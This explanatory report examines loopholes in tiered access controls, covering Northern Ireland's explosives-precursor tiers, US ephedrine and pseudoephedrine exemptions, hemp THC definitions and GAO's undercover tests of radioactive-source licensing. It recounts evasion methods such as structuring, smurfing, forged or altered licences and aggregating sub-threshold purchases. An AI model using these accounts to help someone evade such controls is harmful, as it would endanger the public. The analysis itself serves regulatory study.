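# Exemption loopholes in tiered access schemes for dangerous substances and capabilities

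## What is a tiered access scheme, and why does it contain exemptions?

A tiered access scheme is a set of rules that gives different people different levels of access to a dangerous thing, with stricter checks for higher tiers. Governments run such schemes for chemicals, drugs and advanced computer chips, and some companies run their own for synthetic DNA and powerful AI models. These things are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. A complete ban would end the legitimate uses, and free sale would leave nobody checking for the harmful ones.

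Such schemes usually contain exemptions, which are provisions that free a product, quantity, person or use from a control that would otherwise apply. Anyone who wants to get the item without the control therefore has a reason to qualify for an exemption, or to appear to. A loophole exists where a rule's wording or checks let through something its makers meant to stop.

### A scheme with two tiers

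Northern Ireland's controls on explosives precursors are a convenient example because the law itself uses the word "tier". Explosives precursors are chemicals with everyday uses that people can also turn into home-made explosives. Northern Ireland has required licences for some of them since the early 1970s. In 2014 the UK government merged that system with a new EU regime in *The Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014*.

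Tier 1 consists of chemicals that Northern Ireland already controlled: ammonium nitrate, sodium chlorate, potassium nitrate and sodium nitrate. With few exceptions, companies and private individuals alike need a licence to supply, acquire, import, possess or use them. Tier 2 began with six other chemicals, including hydrogen peroxide, nitric acid and nitromethane, and an amendment in force since June 2026 has added more. Only members of the public need a licence for these. The Northern Ireland Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland)* (2014) identifies a further group of chemicals that the 2014 regulations do not mention. Buyers of these need no licence, but sellers must report suspicious transactions.

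A licence is permission that an official gives a named applicant after a check, which someone with an exemption does not go through. The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland considers the intended use, the storage arrangements, whether another substance would work instead, and whether the applicant is a "fit and proper person". The Secretary of State must refuse a licence if there are reasonable grounds to doubt that the use is legitimate. A licence lasts three years at most.

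A threshold is a quantity, concentration or length below which a control is lighter or absent. A tier 1 licence holder needs written consent from the police for each purchase of more than 500 grams or 500 millilitres, and normally has to apply 14 days ahead. At or below that amount, the licence is enough. Concentration thresholds work in a similar way for tier 2. Under the current rules, a member of the public needs no licence for hydrogen peroxide up to 12% by weight, needs one above 12%, and cannot get one above 35%.

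Lawyers sometimes distinguish exemptions from exclusions, and the 2014 Regulations contain both. The definition of a tier 1 substance excludes certain mixtures, such as one made for commercial supply with no more than 5% potassium nitrate, so these mixtures are not legally tier 1 substances. A police officer on duty or a member of the armed forces may handle a tier 1 substance because the licensing requirement does not apply to them, which is an exemption in the narrow sense. In the broad sense both are exemptions, since neither requires the person to hold a licence. The difference matters mainly in a dispute, because it determines whether the dispute is about what the mixture contains or who has it.

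### Why lawmakers exempt

The most common reason for exemptions is that the controlled substances have many harmless users. In 2014 the Northern Ireland Office noted that nitromethane powers model engines, hydrogen peroxide goes into swimming pool cleaner and sulphuric acid goes into drain cleaner. Its response to a later public consultation, *Amendments to the Control of Explosives Precursors etc. Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2025), lists agriculture, mining, quarrying, food production and education among the legitimate fields of use. A rule that treated all these buyers as suspects would mostly produce paperwork about harmless purchases.

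Licensing also costs money and time. An applicant in Northern Ireland pays £100 for a new tier 1 licence or £35 for tier 2, undergoes police checks that cover criminal records and medical information, and usually waits about six weeks. In 2014 the Northern Ireland Office estimated the continuing cost of the whole scheme at £14,950 to £23,168 a year for businesses and charities and £22,318 a year for the public sector. These small sums are a poor guide to what licensing everybody would cost, because the scheme already leaves out the excepted mixtures and all business use of tier 2 chemicals. Schools, for example, avoid the cost and delay of a tier 2 licence because they count as professional users, although their suppliers must still ask who they are and what the chemical is for.

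Some exemptions are inherited from older law. Earlier Northern Irish law exempted fertiliser and pest fumigants by name. The 2014 Regulations replaced the names with limits on composition, and added notes explaining that fertilisers and fumigants within those limits would stay outside the controls. At least part of the present list therefore reflects which trades lawmakers had long chosen not to restrict, as well as any new assessment of danger.

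Exemptions also make a scheme more complex. In the consultation before the 2014 rules, many respondents thought that a system with several layers of control would be too costly for retailers to run and too hard for the public to understand.

### What an exemption can depend on

An exemption can depend on what the item is, how much of it there is, who receives it, and what it is for. Each of these conditions requires the regulator, or a seller acting in the regulator's place, to observe something different.

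| Condition | Example from Northern Ireland | What someone must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| What the item is | A mixture with no more than 5% potassium nitrate, made for commercial supply, is outside tier 1 | The composition of the product |
| How much there is | A tier 1 licence holder needs no police consent to acquire 500 grams or less | The amount in each sale, and the total over many sales |
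| Who receives it | The armed forces need no tier 1 licence | The recipient's identity and membership of the exempt group |
| What it is for | An individual buying a tier 2 chemical for a trade needs no licence, but needs one for a hobby | The buyer's intention, and later the actual use |

Composition is the easiest of these to check, because a laboratory can examine the item even months later. Shop staff, however, cannot run laboratory tests, and one respondent to the 2025 consultation warned the Northern Ireland Office that some cosmetics makers treat their concentrations as trade secrets, so a retailer may not know how much of a controlled chemical a product contains. Laboratory tests also cannot settle one part of the potassium nitrate exception, because a chemist cannot tell from a sample whether somebody made it "for the purpose of commercial supply".

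A supplier can check the quantity in a single sale by weighing it. Checking a buyer's total across several sales is harder, because someone has to combine the records. In Northern Ireland, the supplier writes each tier 1 sale on the buyer's licence, so the next supplier can see earlier purchases. If a scheme exempts small buyers from licensing, they have no licence on which suppliers can record their purchases.

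A seller can check a recipient's identity against sources that existed before the sale, such as company registers and employers. Verification means checking a claim against a source that the claimant does not control, while attestation means accepting a signed statement without independent proof. Current government guidance, *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*, asks for a mixture of the two when a business wants a tier 2 chemical. The seller must obtain proof of identity, the customer's trade, the company's name and address, and its tax or registration number if it has one. The buyer should also be able to show the employer's authorisation. But the guidance recommends collecting the information on a "customer's statement" that the customer fills in, and a registration number on that form is not verified until somebody looks it up.

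Purpose is the hardest to check, because at the time of sale the buyer can only claim what the substance will be used for. The police form for larger tier 1 purchases, the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI)'s *Application for consent to transactions involving tier 1 substances* (2024), has a space for the applicant to state this purpose. Officials deciding on a licence can look for supporting evidence in the applicant's job or hobbies, and a seller can ask whether the stated use fits the customer's trade. These checks establish that the stated purpose is plausible, but only a later inspection can show whether it is true. The 2014 Regulations require licence holders to open their stores to inspection on request, but this duty does not cover a business that needed no licence.

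The conditions also overlap more than the table suggests. The business exemption for tier 2 depends on the buyer's purpose, although it looks like a status-based exemption, one that depends on who the recipient is. The Regulations define a member of the general public as an individual acting for purposes unconnected with a trade, business or profession. A jeweller is therefore exempt when buying nitric acid for the workshop but not when buying it for an experiment at home. A trade card proves the jeweller's occupation but not the purpose of the purchase.

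### Three ways to abuse an exemption

The most direct abuse is lying to qualify. A private buyer pretends to be a business, or a licence applicant invents a use. Knowingly or recklessly making a false statement in an application for a licence or for police consent is an offence under the 2014 Regulations, so the law can deal with the lie fairly simply once somebody has found it. Finding it is harder and depends on verification.

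Other people qualify for an exemption without lying or hiding anything, by arranging their affairs to fit its wording but not its purpose. The socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet named this practice "creative compliance". Her 2001 paper, *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, gives an example from British payroll taxes. Employers in the financial sector avoided national insurance contributions by paying large bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Employers then paid in fine wine, which was easy to turn into cash and was not traded on an exchange. *Evading international law* (2017), an article on how states and other actors behave under treaties, describes such evasion as a false positive, meaning that it looks like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation.

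American rules on reporting cash transactions treat lying and avoidance as separate wrongs. Banks must report large cash transactions to the government. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Structured transactions* forbids causing a bank to file a report with a material misstatement. A separate paragraph forbids "structuring", which means breaking up transactions to avoid the report. A ban on false statements alone would not cover someone who structures transactions but answers all the bank's questions truthfully.

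The remaining abuse happens after an honest purchase. For example, a company buys a chemical for its real business, and a year later an employee sells some of it to a stranger. This is called diversion, which means moving something obtained lawfully, or under a false claim, to a forbidden user or use. Better checks at the point of sale would not have helped, because everything the company said then was true. Controls after the sale can help, such as stock records, inspections and a duty to report significant losses and thefts. In practice, diversion can be hard to tell from lying. If the buyer already planned the resale when stating the purpose, the statement was false, but an investigator who finds the missing stock a year later may be unable to show when the plan began.

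### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars usually discuss whether better drafting could prevent these problems as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a limit of 500 grams, settles in advance what the law allows. A standard, such as "fit and proper person", leaves someone to decide that in each case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to something they are planning. On that reasoning, a numerical threshold suits a shop where staff make many quick sales.

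Honest buyers can use a published limit to see when they must apply for consent, but evaders can use it just as easily to see how much they can buy without applying. McBarnet lists express exemptions and rigid thresholds among the raw materials of creative compliance, and thinks it works particularly well where the law consists of detailed rules.

A broad standard is harder to evade than a precise rule, but it can leave honest users unsure what they must do. Businesses in Northern Ireland must report any "significant" disappearance or theft of a controlled chemical within 24 hours, and failing to do so is a crime. According to *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*, a loss is significant if the amount is unusual in the circumstances, ordinary shoplifting might not count, and a business in doubt should contact the police. A shopkeeper missing two bottles may well be unsure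 whether to report them. People can also misunderstand a precise rule if they don't know what it covers. Before the 2026 amendment, the Northern Ireland Office found that members of the public wrongly believed they already needed licences for the same chemicals as people in Great Britain.

Broad standards don't always stay broad, either. McBarnet studied British regulators' attempts to use them against creative accounting. Company law had defined a firm as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its shares or controlled who sat on its board. Companies passed debts to firms that met neither test but in which their own directors had twice as many votes as the others. In 1989 Parliament adopted a wider definition based on actual control, and companies responded with joint ventures split exactly in half, in which each partner said it controlled nothing. A separate accounting standard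 required companies to report the substance of a transaction instead of its legal form. It took nine years and four drafts because critics called it vague and uncertain. They demanded guidance, and some companies began to read the detailed examples in it as new rules. When McBarnet wrote, the enforcement panel, whose chairman thought its powers "draconian", had never used its power to override literal compliance in a case of creative accounting.

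In *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, the law professor Samuel Buell (2011) proposes that courts respond to evasion by asking whether a person acted in good faith. This would distinguish someone who happened to fall below a threshold from someone who planned to. He finds serious faults in the three usual responses. Tolerating evasion is a mistake when much of the harmful activity moves to the edge of the rule. Constantly rewriting narrow rules is expensive and leaves the law lagging behind new forms of evasion. Broad standards catch people who do not deserve punishment and give enforcers too much discretion.

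This is useful in prosecutions, where a court can study messages, payments and patterns of purchases, but much less useful before a sale. The closest the Northern Ireland scheme comes to checking intentions beforehand is the Secretary of State's duty to refuse a licence where there are reasonable grounds to doubt the user's intentions, and that duty arises only when somebody applies. When a business buys a tier 2 chemical under the exemption, no official considers its intentions, so the seller has to judge them from a form and a conversation.

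## What happens when some products containing a controlled substance are exempt?

When a product is exempt, nobody has to assess the buyer. A shop that may sell cold tablets without paperwork can sell them to anyone, and a customer who wants them for an illegal purpose can buy them without lying. The legal definition of the exempt product therefore matters a great deal, because people who want the controlled substance will look for it in any form the definition exempts.

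The United States has a long public record of such an exemption, covering medicines that contain ephedrine, which treats asthma, or pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold remedies. Both are also precursors of methamphetamine, meaning chemicals from which illegal laboratories make the drug. Between 1988 and 2006, Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces federal drug law, repeatedly narrowed the exemption, usually after traffickers had switched to a product that was still exempt.

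### From bulk powder to cold tablets

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 required suppliers of certain chemicals to keep records of large sales and report suspicious ones, but it exempted lawfully marketed medicines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Regulation of Sales of Over-the-Counter Cold and Allergy Medication*, selling a listed chemical in such a medicine was generally not a "regulated transaction", so the retailer did not have the detailed duties that came with one. This protected patients and the shops that served them. Traffickers who had relied on bulk powder switched to tablets and capsules with ephedrine as their only active ingredient. The DEA's own history, *Chemical Control*, describes this as taking advantage of a loophole.

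Congress responded with the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993, which took effect in April 1994. It ended the exemption for medicines containing ephedrine alone or combined with only a "therapeutically insignificant" amount of another ingredient. Distributors now had to register, but the record-keeping threshold remained one kilogram, equivalent to more than 48,800 tablets, until the DEA abolished it in November 1994. Pseudoephedrine stayed exempt because traffickers rarely used it when Congress passed the act.

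According to the DEA's *Removal of Exemption for Certain Pseudoephedrine Products* (1996), traffickers soon moved to pseudoephedrine and to medicines that combined ephedrine with another active ingredient. Pseudoephedrine was the raw material in 22% of the methamphetamine laboratories seized in the first nine months of 1995. By the end of the year, the figure was at least 28% of 327 laboratories. The 1993 act allowed the Attorney General to remove the exemption for any medicine found to be diverted, so the DEA could act on pseudoephedrine without a new law.

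The DEA estimated that full controls would reach some 750,000 retailers, and its rule of August 1996 set a lenient threshold for them of 48 grams, twice what it had first proposed and enough for 244 days at the maximum recommended dose. The threshold would have caught the later orders of one customer described in the rule, who asked a pharmacist for 300 tablets, then 10,000, then 50,000. Repeated smaller purchases would have escaped it, because it applied to each transaction separately. Retailers had feared that a cumulative limit would force them to keep the tablets behind the counter and record every sale, and the DEA assured them that they would have to do neither.

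Congress then legislated again with the *Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996*, which became law on 3 October, four days before the DEA's rule was due to take effect. The act brought combination ephedrine medicines under control and, a year later, pseudoephedrine. But it generally exempted retail sales in blister packs, which make users press out tablets one at a time. Congress presumably thought these packs would be a nuisance for anyone who needed thousands of tablets. A further act in 2000 cut the pseudoephedrine threshold to 9 grams per sale and kept the packaging exemption.

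The DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) reports that most retailers treated the threshold as a sales limit because they did not want to register or keep records. Only two in the country had registered. However, the threshold generally did not apply to blister packs, which contained much of the product.

Congress decided that these limits had failed and passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, signed in March 2006. The act required blister packs for tablets and capsules, except where technically infeasible, and stopped exempting products because they came in them. Sellers may sell a customer no more than 3.6 grams of each chemical a day across all transactions, and customers may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days. The daily limit is about 18 days' supply at the maximum dose, compared with 244 days under the 1996 rule. Shops must keep the medicines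 behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a logbook, which the shop keeps for at least two years. The only sale exempt from the logbook is a single package with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, the amount in one ordinary tablet.

So the retailers' fear of 1996 had come true within ten years, and the control now depended largely on the buyer rather than the product. Buyers could still split their purchases between shops. Ordinary shops have to enforce the daily limit, but the 30-day limit applies to the customer, and one shop's logbook doesn't show what the same person bought in another. Organised groups sent many people to many shops, each buying a permitted amount. This is known as smurfing, and it works like "structuring" cash transactions. *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, a study of what such rules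 cost shoppers, reports that at least a dozen states later required pharmacies to record buyers' identifying information. Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription.

### Did closing the exemptions reduce drug use?

The sudden changes in the law created natural experiments, in which researchers compare what happened before and after an outside event. Cunningham and Liu (2003) studied monthly methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada. They fitted a statistical model to each series, allowing for trends, seasons and similarity between consecutive months, and estimated how much the average level shifted when each regulation took effect.

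Admissions fell sharply after the controls on bulk powder (1989), single-ingredient ephedrine (1995) and pseudoephedrine (1997), but did not fall after the 1996 controls on combination products. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003), an editorial on the study, compared the results with other indicators, some of which appear below.

| Change after each control | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 |
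|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions, states studied | −35% (California only) | −48% to −71% | −38% to −61% |
| Methamphetamine mentions in emergency departments, national | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Mentions of other drugs in emergency departments, national | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Methamphetamine mentions by medical examiners, six cities | +9% | −4% | −23% |

The 2003 study had no comparison series, so the figures for other drugs matter most. In 1989 the Colombian and US governments were attacking the cocaine trade, and emergency visits involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana all fell. Some or even most of the drop in methamphetamine cases may have had the same cause, whatever it was. The results for 1995 and 1997 are more convincing because the figures for other drugs did not follow the same pattern.

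Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (2024), a later review of twelve studies by Cunningham and colleagues, adds some support. Cunningham's team found that methamphetamine arrests in California fell by 51% after the 1995 control, while arrests for marijuana, heroin and cocaine, used as comparisons, did not change. The size of the effects is less certain, since Giommoni puts the 1997 falls in hospital admissions at 25% to 77%, a wider range than Reuter and Caulkins give.

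Hospital admissions are also an imperfect measure of drug use. They may mostly reflect new users, who judge doses badly, or heavy users, who may cut down without stopping. Cunningham and Liu measured how far admissions dropped, but the benefit to public health depends on how long they stayed down, and the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months.

In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled in the 1995 episode and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35% and use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

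Because the shock was so large and its source was known, this is strong evidence that cutting off precursors can disrupt a drug market. It is weaker evidence about the effect of exemptions. Ending the exemption for single-ingredient ephedrine in April 1994 brought the suppliers within the DEA's reach, and the same act let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. But the DEA still had to act against the suppliers, and the shock came more than a year later, when in May 1995 it shut down two that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors. Nobody can tell from this episode what the change in the law would have done without those closures.

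The two accounts of 1995 also differ on prices. Reuter and Caulkins found no increase that year in the official quarterly series. This may be because a rise that lasted less than four months would be easy to miss in quarterly figures.

Prices and admissions alone can't show how the market recovered. Pseudoephedrine, which was still exempt, may be part of the explanation, since the DEA's figures show that the share of laboratories using it was growing in the same months.

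The evidence on retail limits is less encouraging. Giommoni reports that the four federal rules aimed at retail sales, including the two stages of the 2005 act, had little or no effect on indicators of methamphetamine use. State limits did reduce the number of laboratories. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated a fall of 36%. Both findings could be true if the laws mainly stopped small local producers while larger ones, many of them in Mexico, kept supplying the market. Having fewer laboratories may be worthwhile anyway, but the number of laboratories is a poor measure of how much methamphetamine people use.

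The burden of the controls on patients and businesses is still largely unknown. Reuter and Caulkins pointed out in 2003 that this burden might continue long after traffickers had adapted, in which case even a control that worked at first could eventually do more harm than good. In 2024, Giommoni was still calling for research on the side effects for legal trade.

### Reversing the default for mixtures

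The 1988 act also exempted chemical mixtures, so a listed chemical generally left the scheme once a manufacturer combined it with an unlisted one. The DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures Containing the List I Chemicals Ephedrine, N-Methylephedrine, N-Methylpseudoephedrine*, a rule that took effect in June 2003, explains how traffickers used these mixtures as an unregulated source of listed chemicals.

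The 1993 act made every mixture containing a listed chemical subject to control unless a regulation exempted it. To qualify for an exemption, a mixture must be hard to use in making illegal drugs, and the listed chemical in it must be hard to recover. Before the act, a new product was free of controls until Congress noticed it and changed the law, and that delay helped traffickers. The delay now falls on manufacturers, because a new product is controlled until someone shows that it meets the test.

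The DEA went on treating all chemical mixtures as exempt while it worked out which ones should be, and for ephedrine this lasted nine more years. It proposed regulations in October 1994, withdrew them that December after industry objected, and tried again in 1998. Meanwhile, companies launched dietary supplements made from the ephedra plant, with high levels of ephedrine. Several advertised that their products were chemical mixtures and therefore free of DEA controls. Some distributors' medicines had already turned up in illegal laboratories. Supplements were rarely found there, so the DEA was acting partly on what it expected to happen.

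The 2003 rule automatically exempts mixtures with no more than 5% ephedrine and pseudoephedrine by weight. (British law draws a similar line for preparations weak in morphine, which gave rise to the case *R v Hunt*.) The DEA had proposed 2%, but manufacturers sent in labels from six typical supplements, and at least five were between 2% and 5%. It accepted their case for 5% and rejected three other requests:

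- **A limit of 6%.** Bulk ephedra extract contains 6% to 8%, so some of it would have become exempt.
- **An exemption for all supplements with several ingredients.** A manufacturer could fit that description with a product that was rich in ephedrine and padded with harmless substances.
- **A maximum amount per pill.** The supplement makers kept to 25 milligrams, but medicines containing exactly that amount were common in illegal laboratories.

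A manufacturer whose product is above 5% can apply for an exemption by giving the DEA the exact formula. Commenters asked for a decision within 5 or 21 days, but the DEA refused to set any deadline. It also refused to let one firm's exemption cover every maker of the same mixture, because formulas are often trade secrets and a rival could not know whether its own was identical. Firms can, however, apply jointly. This process burdens manufacturers, but the automatic exemption keeps the burden tolerable. Thousands of mixtures are on the market, most are of no use to traffickers, and few should need an application.

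In a 2011 rule on mixtures of another chemical, the DEA noted that under the test it could not consider packaging or a manufacturer's business practices, such as selling only to known customers. For medicines, however, packaging had been the basis of an exemption for almost a decade.

Closing an exemption does not guarantee a smaller drug supply. Giommoni's review includes a 2005 rule that ended an exemption for mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin. The researchers found no change afterwards in heroin's price or purity, or in the amounts seized.

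### Hemp and the choice of what to measure

American hemp law shows that a regulator can check a product's composition accurately and still miss what makes it dangerous. Hemp and marijuana are the same plant, cannabis. In 2018 Congress removed hemp from the list of controlled drugs and defined it as cannabis with no more than 0.3% by dry weight of delta-9 THC (tetrahydrocannabinol), the compound most responsible for marijuana's high. Lawmakers had in mind products such as paper, biofuel and biodegradable plastics, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government.

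The definition covered only delta-9 THC, which left the legal status of products made with close relatives, such as delta-8 and delta-10 THC, unclear. Manufacturers used this ambiguity to sell intoxicating goods as hemp. The definition also limited the concentration of delta-9 THC but not the total amount, so a four-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams and stay within the 0.3% limit. Hemp gummies usually contain 2.5 to 10 milligrams, according to PerezUribe Guinassi in *Part of a federal ban on hemp products has now begun*. Petrol stations and convenience shops sold intoxicating hemp products, often in states where recreational marijuana was illegal.

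Congress changed the definition on 12 November 2025, in the spending law that ended a government shutdown. STL.News' *Federal Hemp THC Restrictions Threaten Billions* (2026) describes the new terms. The 0.3% limit now covers total THC, including THCA, a compound that turns into THC when heated. Each container of a finished product may hold no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and other cannabinoids with similar effects (cannabinoids are the family of compounds that includes THC). The new definition also excludes cannabinoids the plant cannot produce naturally, and natural ones manufactured outside the plant.

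The phrase "similar effects" deals with substitution more directly than any of the ephedrine laws did, because a new compound can count towards the limit without another act of Congress. But sellers need to know which compounds are covered. The National Law Review's *Navigating New Hemp Laws* notes that the Food and Drug Administration had 90 days, until February 2026, to publish lists of the relevant cannabinoids. In mid-November it had still not published the list of cannabinoids that the plant produces naturally.

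The new definition was due to take effect on 12 November 2026, but in September Congress postponed most of it to 11 December. Mondaq's *A Temporary Reprieve For Hemp-THC Products* (2026) reports that the Senate first rejected, by 61 votes to 32, Senator Ted Budd's attempt to remove the delay. Only the ban on cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce began on the original date. Chris Karazin, who runs a hemp company in North Carolina, told PerezUribe Guinassi that this ban would have "a pretty minimal impact" on shops there. Sellers take the ban to mean that a compound is still lawful if it can occur in the plant at all, however the manufacturer made it. Many have withdrawn two compounds whose status is doubtful and kept the rest on sale. Their reading will be much harder to defend if the postponed exclusion of natural compounds made outside the plant takes effect.

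The industry mainly objects that the new limit is far too low. A drink with 5 milligrams of THC contains more than twelve times the permitted amount. Legal Reader's *Federal Hemp Rules Restricting THC Face Pushback* reports estimates by the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, a trade group, that the change could eliminate about 95% of the market for hemp-derived cannabinoids, cost more than $30 billion in revenue and affect more than 200,000 jobs. The group has an interest in the outcome, but few people dispute that most of the intoxicating products would disappear from the market. So would some oils made from CBD, which does not intoxicate, because they contain traces of THC. Mondaq's *Navigating The Next Phase Of Hemp Regulation* notes that a December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to work with Congress on preserving access to suitable CBD products. Hemp firms say they would accept age limits,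 testing and accurate labels, and warn that a ban would push buyers towards illegal sellers.

State cannabis regulators and licensed marijuana shops have generally welcomed the change. They argue that hemp sellers put the licensed trade at a disadvantage by offering similar intoxicants with much lower taxes and fewer obligations. Budd and 13 other Republican senators objected to convenience stores selling intoxicating products in packaging that resembles sweets. The case for closing the gap is strong, since hemp products often faced no controls while nearly identical marijuana products faced strict ones. But Congress could have closed it by regulating hemp products instead of setting a 0.4-milligram limit that bans most of them.

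Tennessee has allowed some THC gummies and drinks to stay on sale under state rules that require licensed retailers, in-person sales and a minimum age of 21, according to Thunder 1320's *Federal hemp restrictions set to take effect Dec. 11* (2026). Most of these products would count as marijuana under the new federal definition. Senator Rand Paul has proposed letting states opt out, but as of 2 December the federal restrictions were still due to take effect on 11 December.

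If the federal ban on most hemp THC products holds, they will not disappear everywhere, because Congress cannot force states to criminalize them. High Times' *Washington Is About to Ban Most Hemp THC* counts 16 states where sales would probably continue under state law, 25 where they would stop and 9 where the outcome is unclear. Sellers in those 16 states could no longer lawfully ship across state lines, and 13 of the 16 have no legal market in recreational marijuana.

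## What happens when small quantities face lighter checks?

A quantity threshold saves effort where a small amount of something can do little harm. It fails if the small amount is more harmful than the regulator assumed, or if someone collects enough small amounts to make a large one. Both problems have occurred in American controls on radioactive sources.

A radioactive source is radioactive material sealed in a capsule or bonded into a solid. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, and manufacturers use them to sterilise medical instruments and find flaws in metal welds. Terrorists could use one in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian sources in the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the NRC's licensing controls three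 times by sending investigators posing as buyers. It published the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022.

### Categories of source

The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks quantities of radioactive material in five categories, based on the smallest amount that could permanently injure a person. This amount differs by material, so a category has no fixed weight. The definitions in the table come from GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022).

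| Category | Amount, compared with the smallest that could cause permanent injury | How a US seller must check the buyer's licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 1,000 times | Confirm it with the regulator or in the NRC's verification system |
| 2 | At least 10 times, but less than 1,000 | The same |
| 3 | At least equal, but less than 10 times | Choose from several methods, including obtaining a copy |
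| 4 and 5 | Unlikely to cause permanent injury | As for Category 3; the smallest amounts need no licence |

A buyer needs a licence for both Category 2 and Category 3 material, but a seller of Category 3 material need not check that licence with the regulator. Holders of Category 1 and 2 material must investigate the background of anyone with unescorted access to it, be able to detect intruders at all times, and report each transfer to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day. Holders of Category 3 material have only a general duty to secure it and keep control of it. Two sources of nearly equal strength can therefore fall under very different rules if one is just above the Category 2 threshold and the other just below.

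The licence may come from any of 42 authorities, because the NRC can hand licensing over to states. Indiana became the 41st to take it on in September 2026. The NRC now handles about 10% of the country's more than 18,000 licences and the states issue the rest, according to WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026). Some sellers must receive licences from authorities whose documents they have rarely seen.

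### The undercover tests

GAO recommended in 2003 that nobody should be able to buy radioactive material until the NRC had verified its intended use. The first undercover test examined whether the licensing process would stop a buyer with no real business. Investigators applied to the NRC in October 2006, according to Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007). Woodward, a GAO official, reports in *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program* (2017) that they used two fake businesses and obtained one genuine licence for a Category 4 quantity. The investigators altered that licence and used it to secure commitments to sell them a dangerous quantity.

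GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) set out the findings, and World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC* lists the three recommendations: that the NRC consider compulsory visits to new licensees, periodically review its licence examiners' work, and look for ways to prevent counterfeiting. The NRC suspended this kind of licensing when it learned of the test, then required new applicants either to receive a visit or to come in and prove they were genuine. But in its public statement the NRC (2007) called the materials "far less dangerous" than those it had dealt with first, and compared the radiation from such a bomb to a CAT scan of the chest and stomach.

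GAO ran the second test to see whether the changes made since 2007 had worked. It submitted three licence applications in the first half of 2015, each under a different company name, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Regulators rejected two. The official handling the third accepted GAO's assurances without scrutinising key aspects of the business, Exchange Monitor reports, although GAO had done nothing to make the site look like a working company. GAO received a licence for a Category 3 quantity, altered it, and secured commitments from sellers for several such quantities that together would have reached Category 2.

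After this test, GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) recommended that the NRC add all Category 3 licences to its central licensing database and all Category 3 sources to the national tracking system. It also recommended that sellers be required to confirm Category 3 licences with the issuing regulator until those changes were made, and that every applicant unknown to the regulator undergo an on-site security review.

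In the third test, GAO used a forged licence instead of applying for one. Investigators used shell companies to order a Category 3 quantity from each of two American sellers. Both sellers sent invoices, took payment and shipped the material. The investigators refused each shipment on arrival so that it would be returned immediately. GAO concluded that someone could have collected a Category 2 quantity in this way. It recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator, and make licences harder to forge or alter.

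The tests show that a false buyer could succeed, but two sellers and three applications are far too few to show how often one would. The two rejections in 2015 suggest that some officials were already screening applicants well. GAO did not try to buy Category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers would have had to confirm the licence, so it did not directly test the stricter rule.

The best evidence for that rule comes from a failed purchase. GAO also wanted to test border controls and was ready to buy from a foreign seller, but the seller contacted the state named on the forged licence. State officials recognised the fraud and alerted the FBI. No American regulation required the seller to check with the state, and doing so was against its financial interest.

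### What the issuer can confirm

A copy of a licence is closer to attestation than to verification, because the buyer supplies it. The seller can confirm that the licence is genuine only by checking with the issuer or in a database that the issuer keeps up to date.

The seller also has to confirm with the issuer what the licence allows, not just that it exists. In the 2007 and 2016 tests, regulators had issued licences to GAO's companies, so a seller who asked only whether the company had a licence would have heard that it did. Only comparing the order with the issuer's own record of what the licence allowed would have revealed the alterations.

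The draft rule that NRC staff sent to the commissioners for approval in December 2022 included both points (Dorman, 2022, *Proposed Rule*). It would have required anyone selling a Category 3 quantity to confirm, through the NRC's verification system or with the issuer, that the buyer's licence was valid and covered the type, form and quantity of material ordered. For many licences this would have meant contacting a state office, since in 2024 only 13 of the 39 states then issuing licences kept their Category 3 licences in the central database.

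### Small purchases that add up

Even a careful check of each sale can miss the buyer's total. Suppose stricter checks begin at 100 units and a company's licence allows it to hold 60. The company buys 40 units from each of three sellers. Each order is below both limits, but the company ends up with 120 units, which is twice what its licence allows and above the threshold for stricter checks. No seller can tell, because each knows only about its own sale. Building up a large quantity this way is called aggregation. Buyers of pseudoephedrine did the same by going from shop to shop, and the 50-nucleotide threshold in DNA synthesis screening raises a similar problem.

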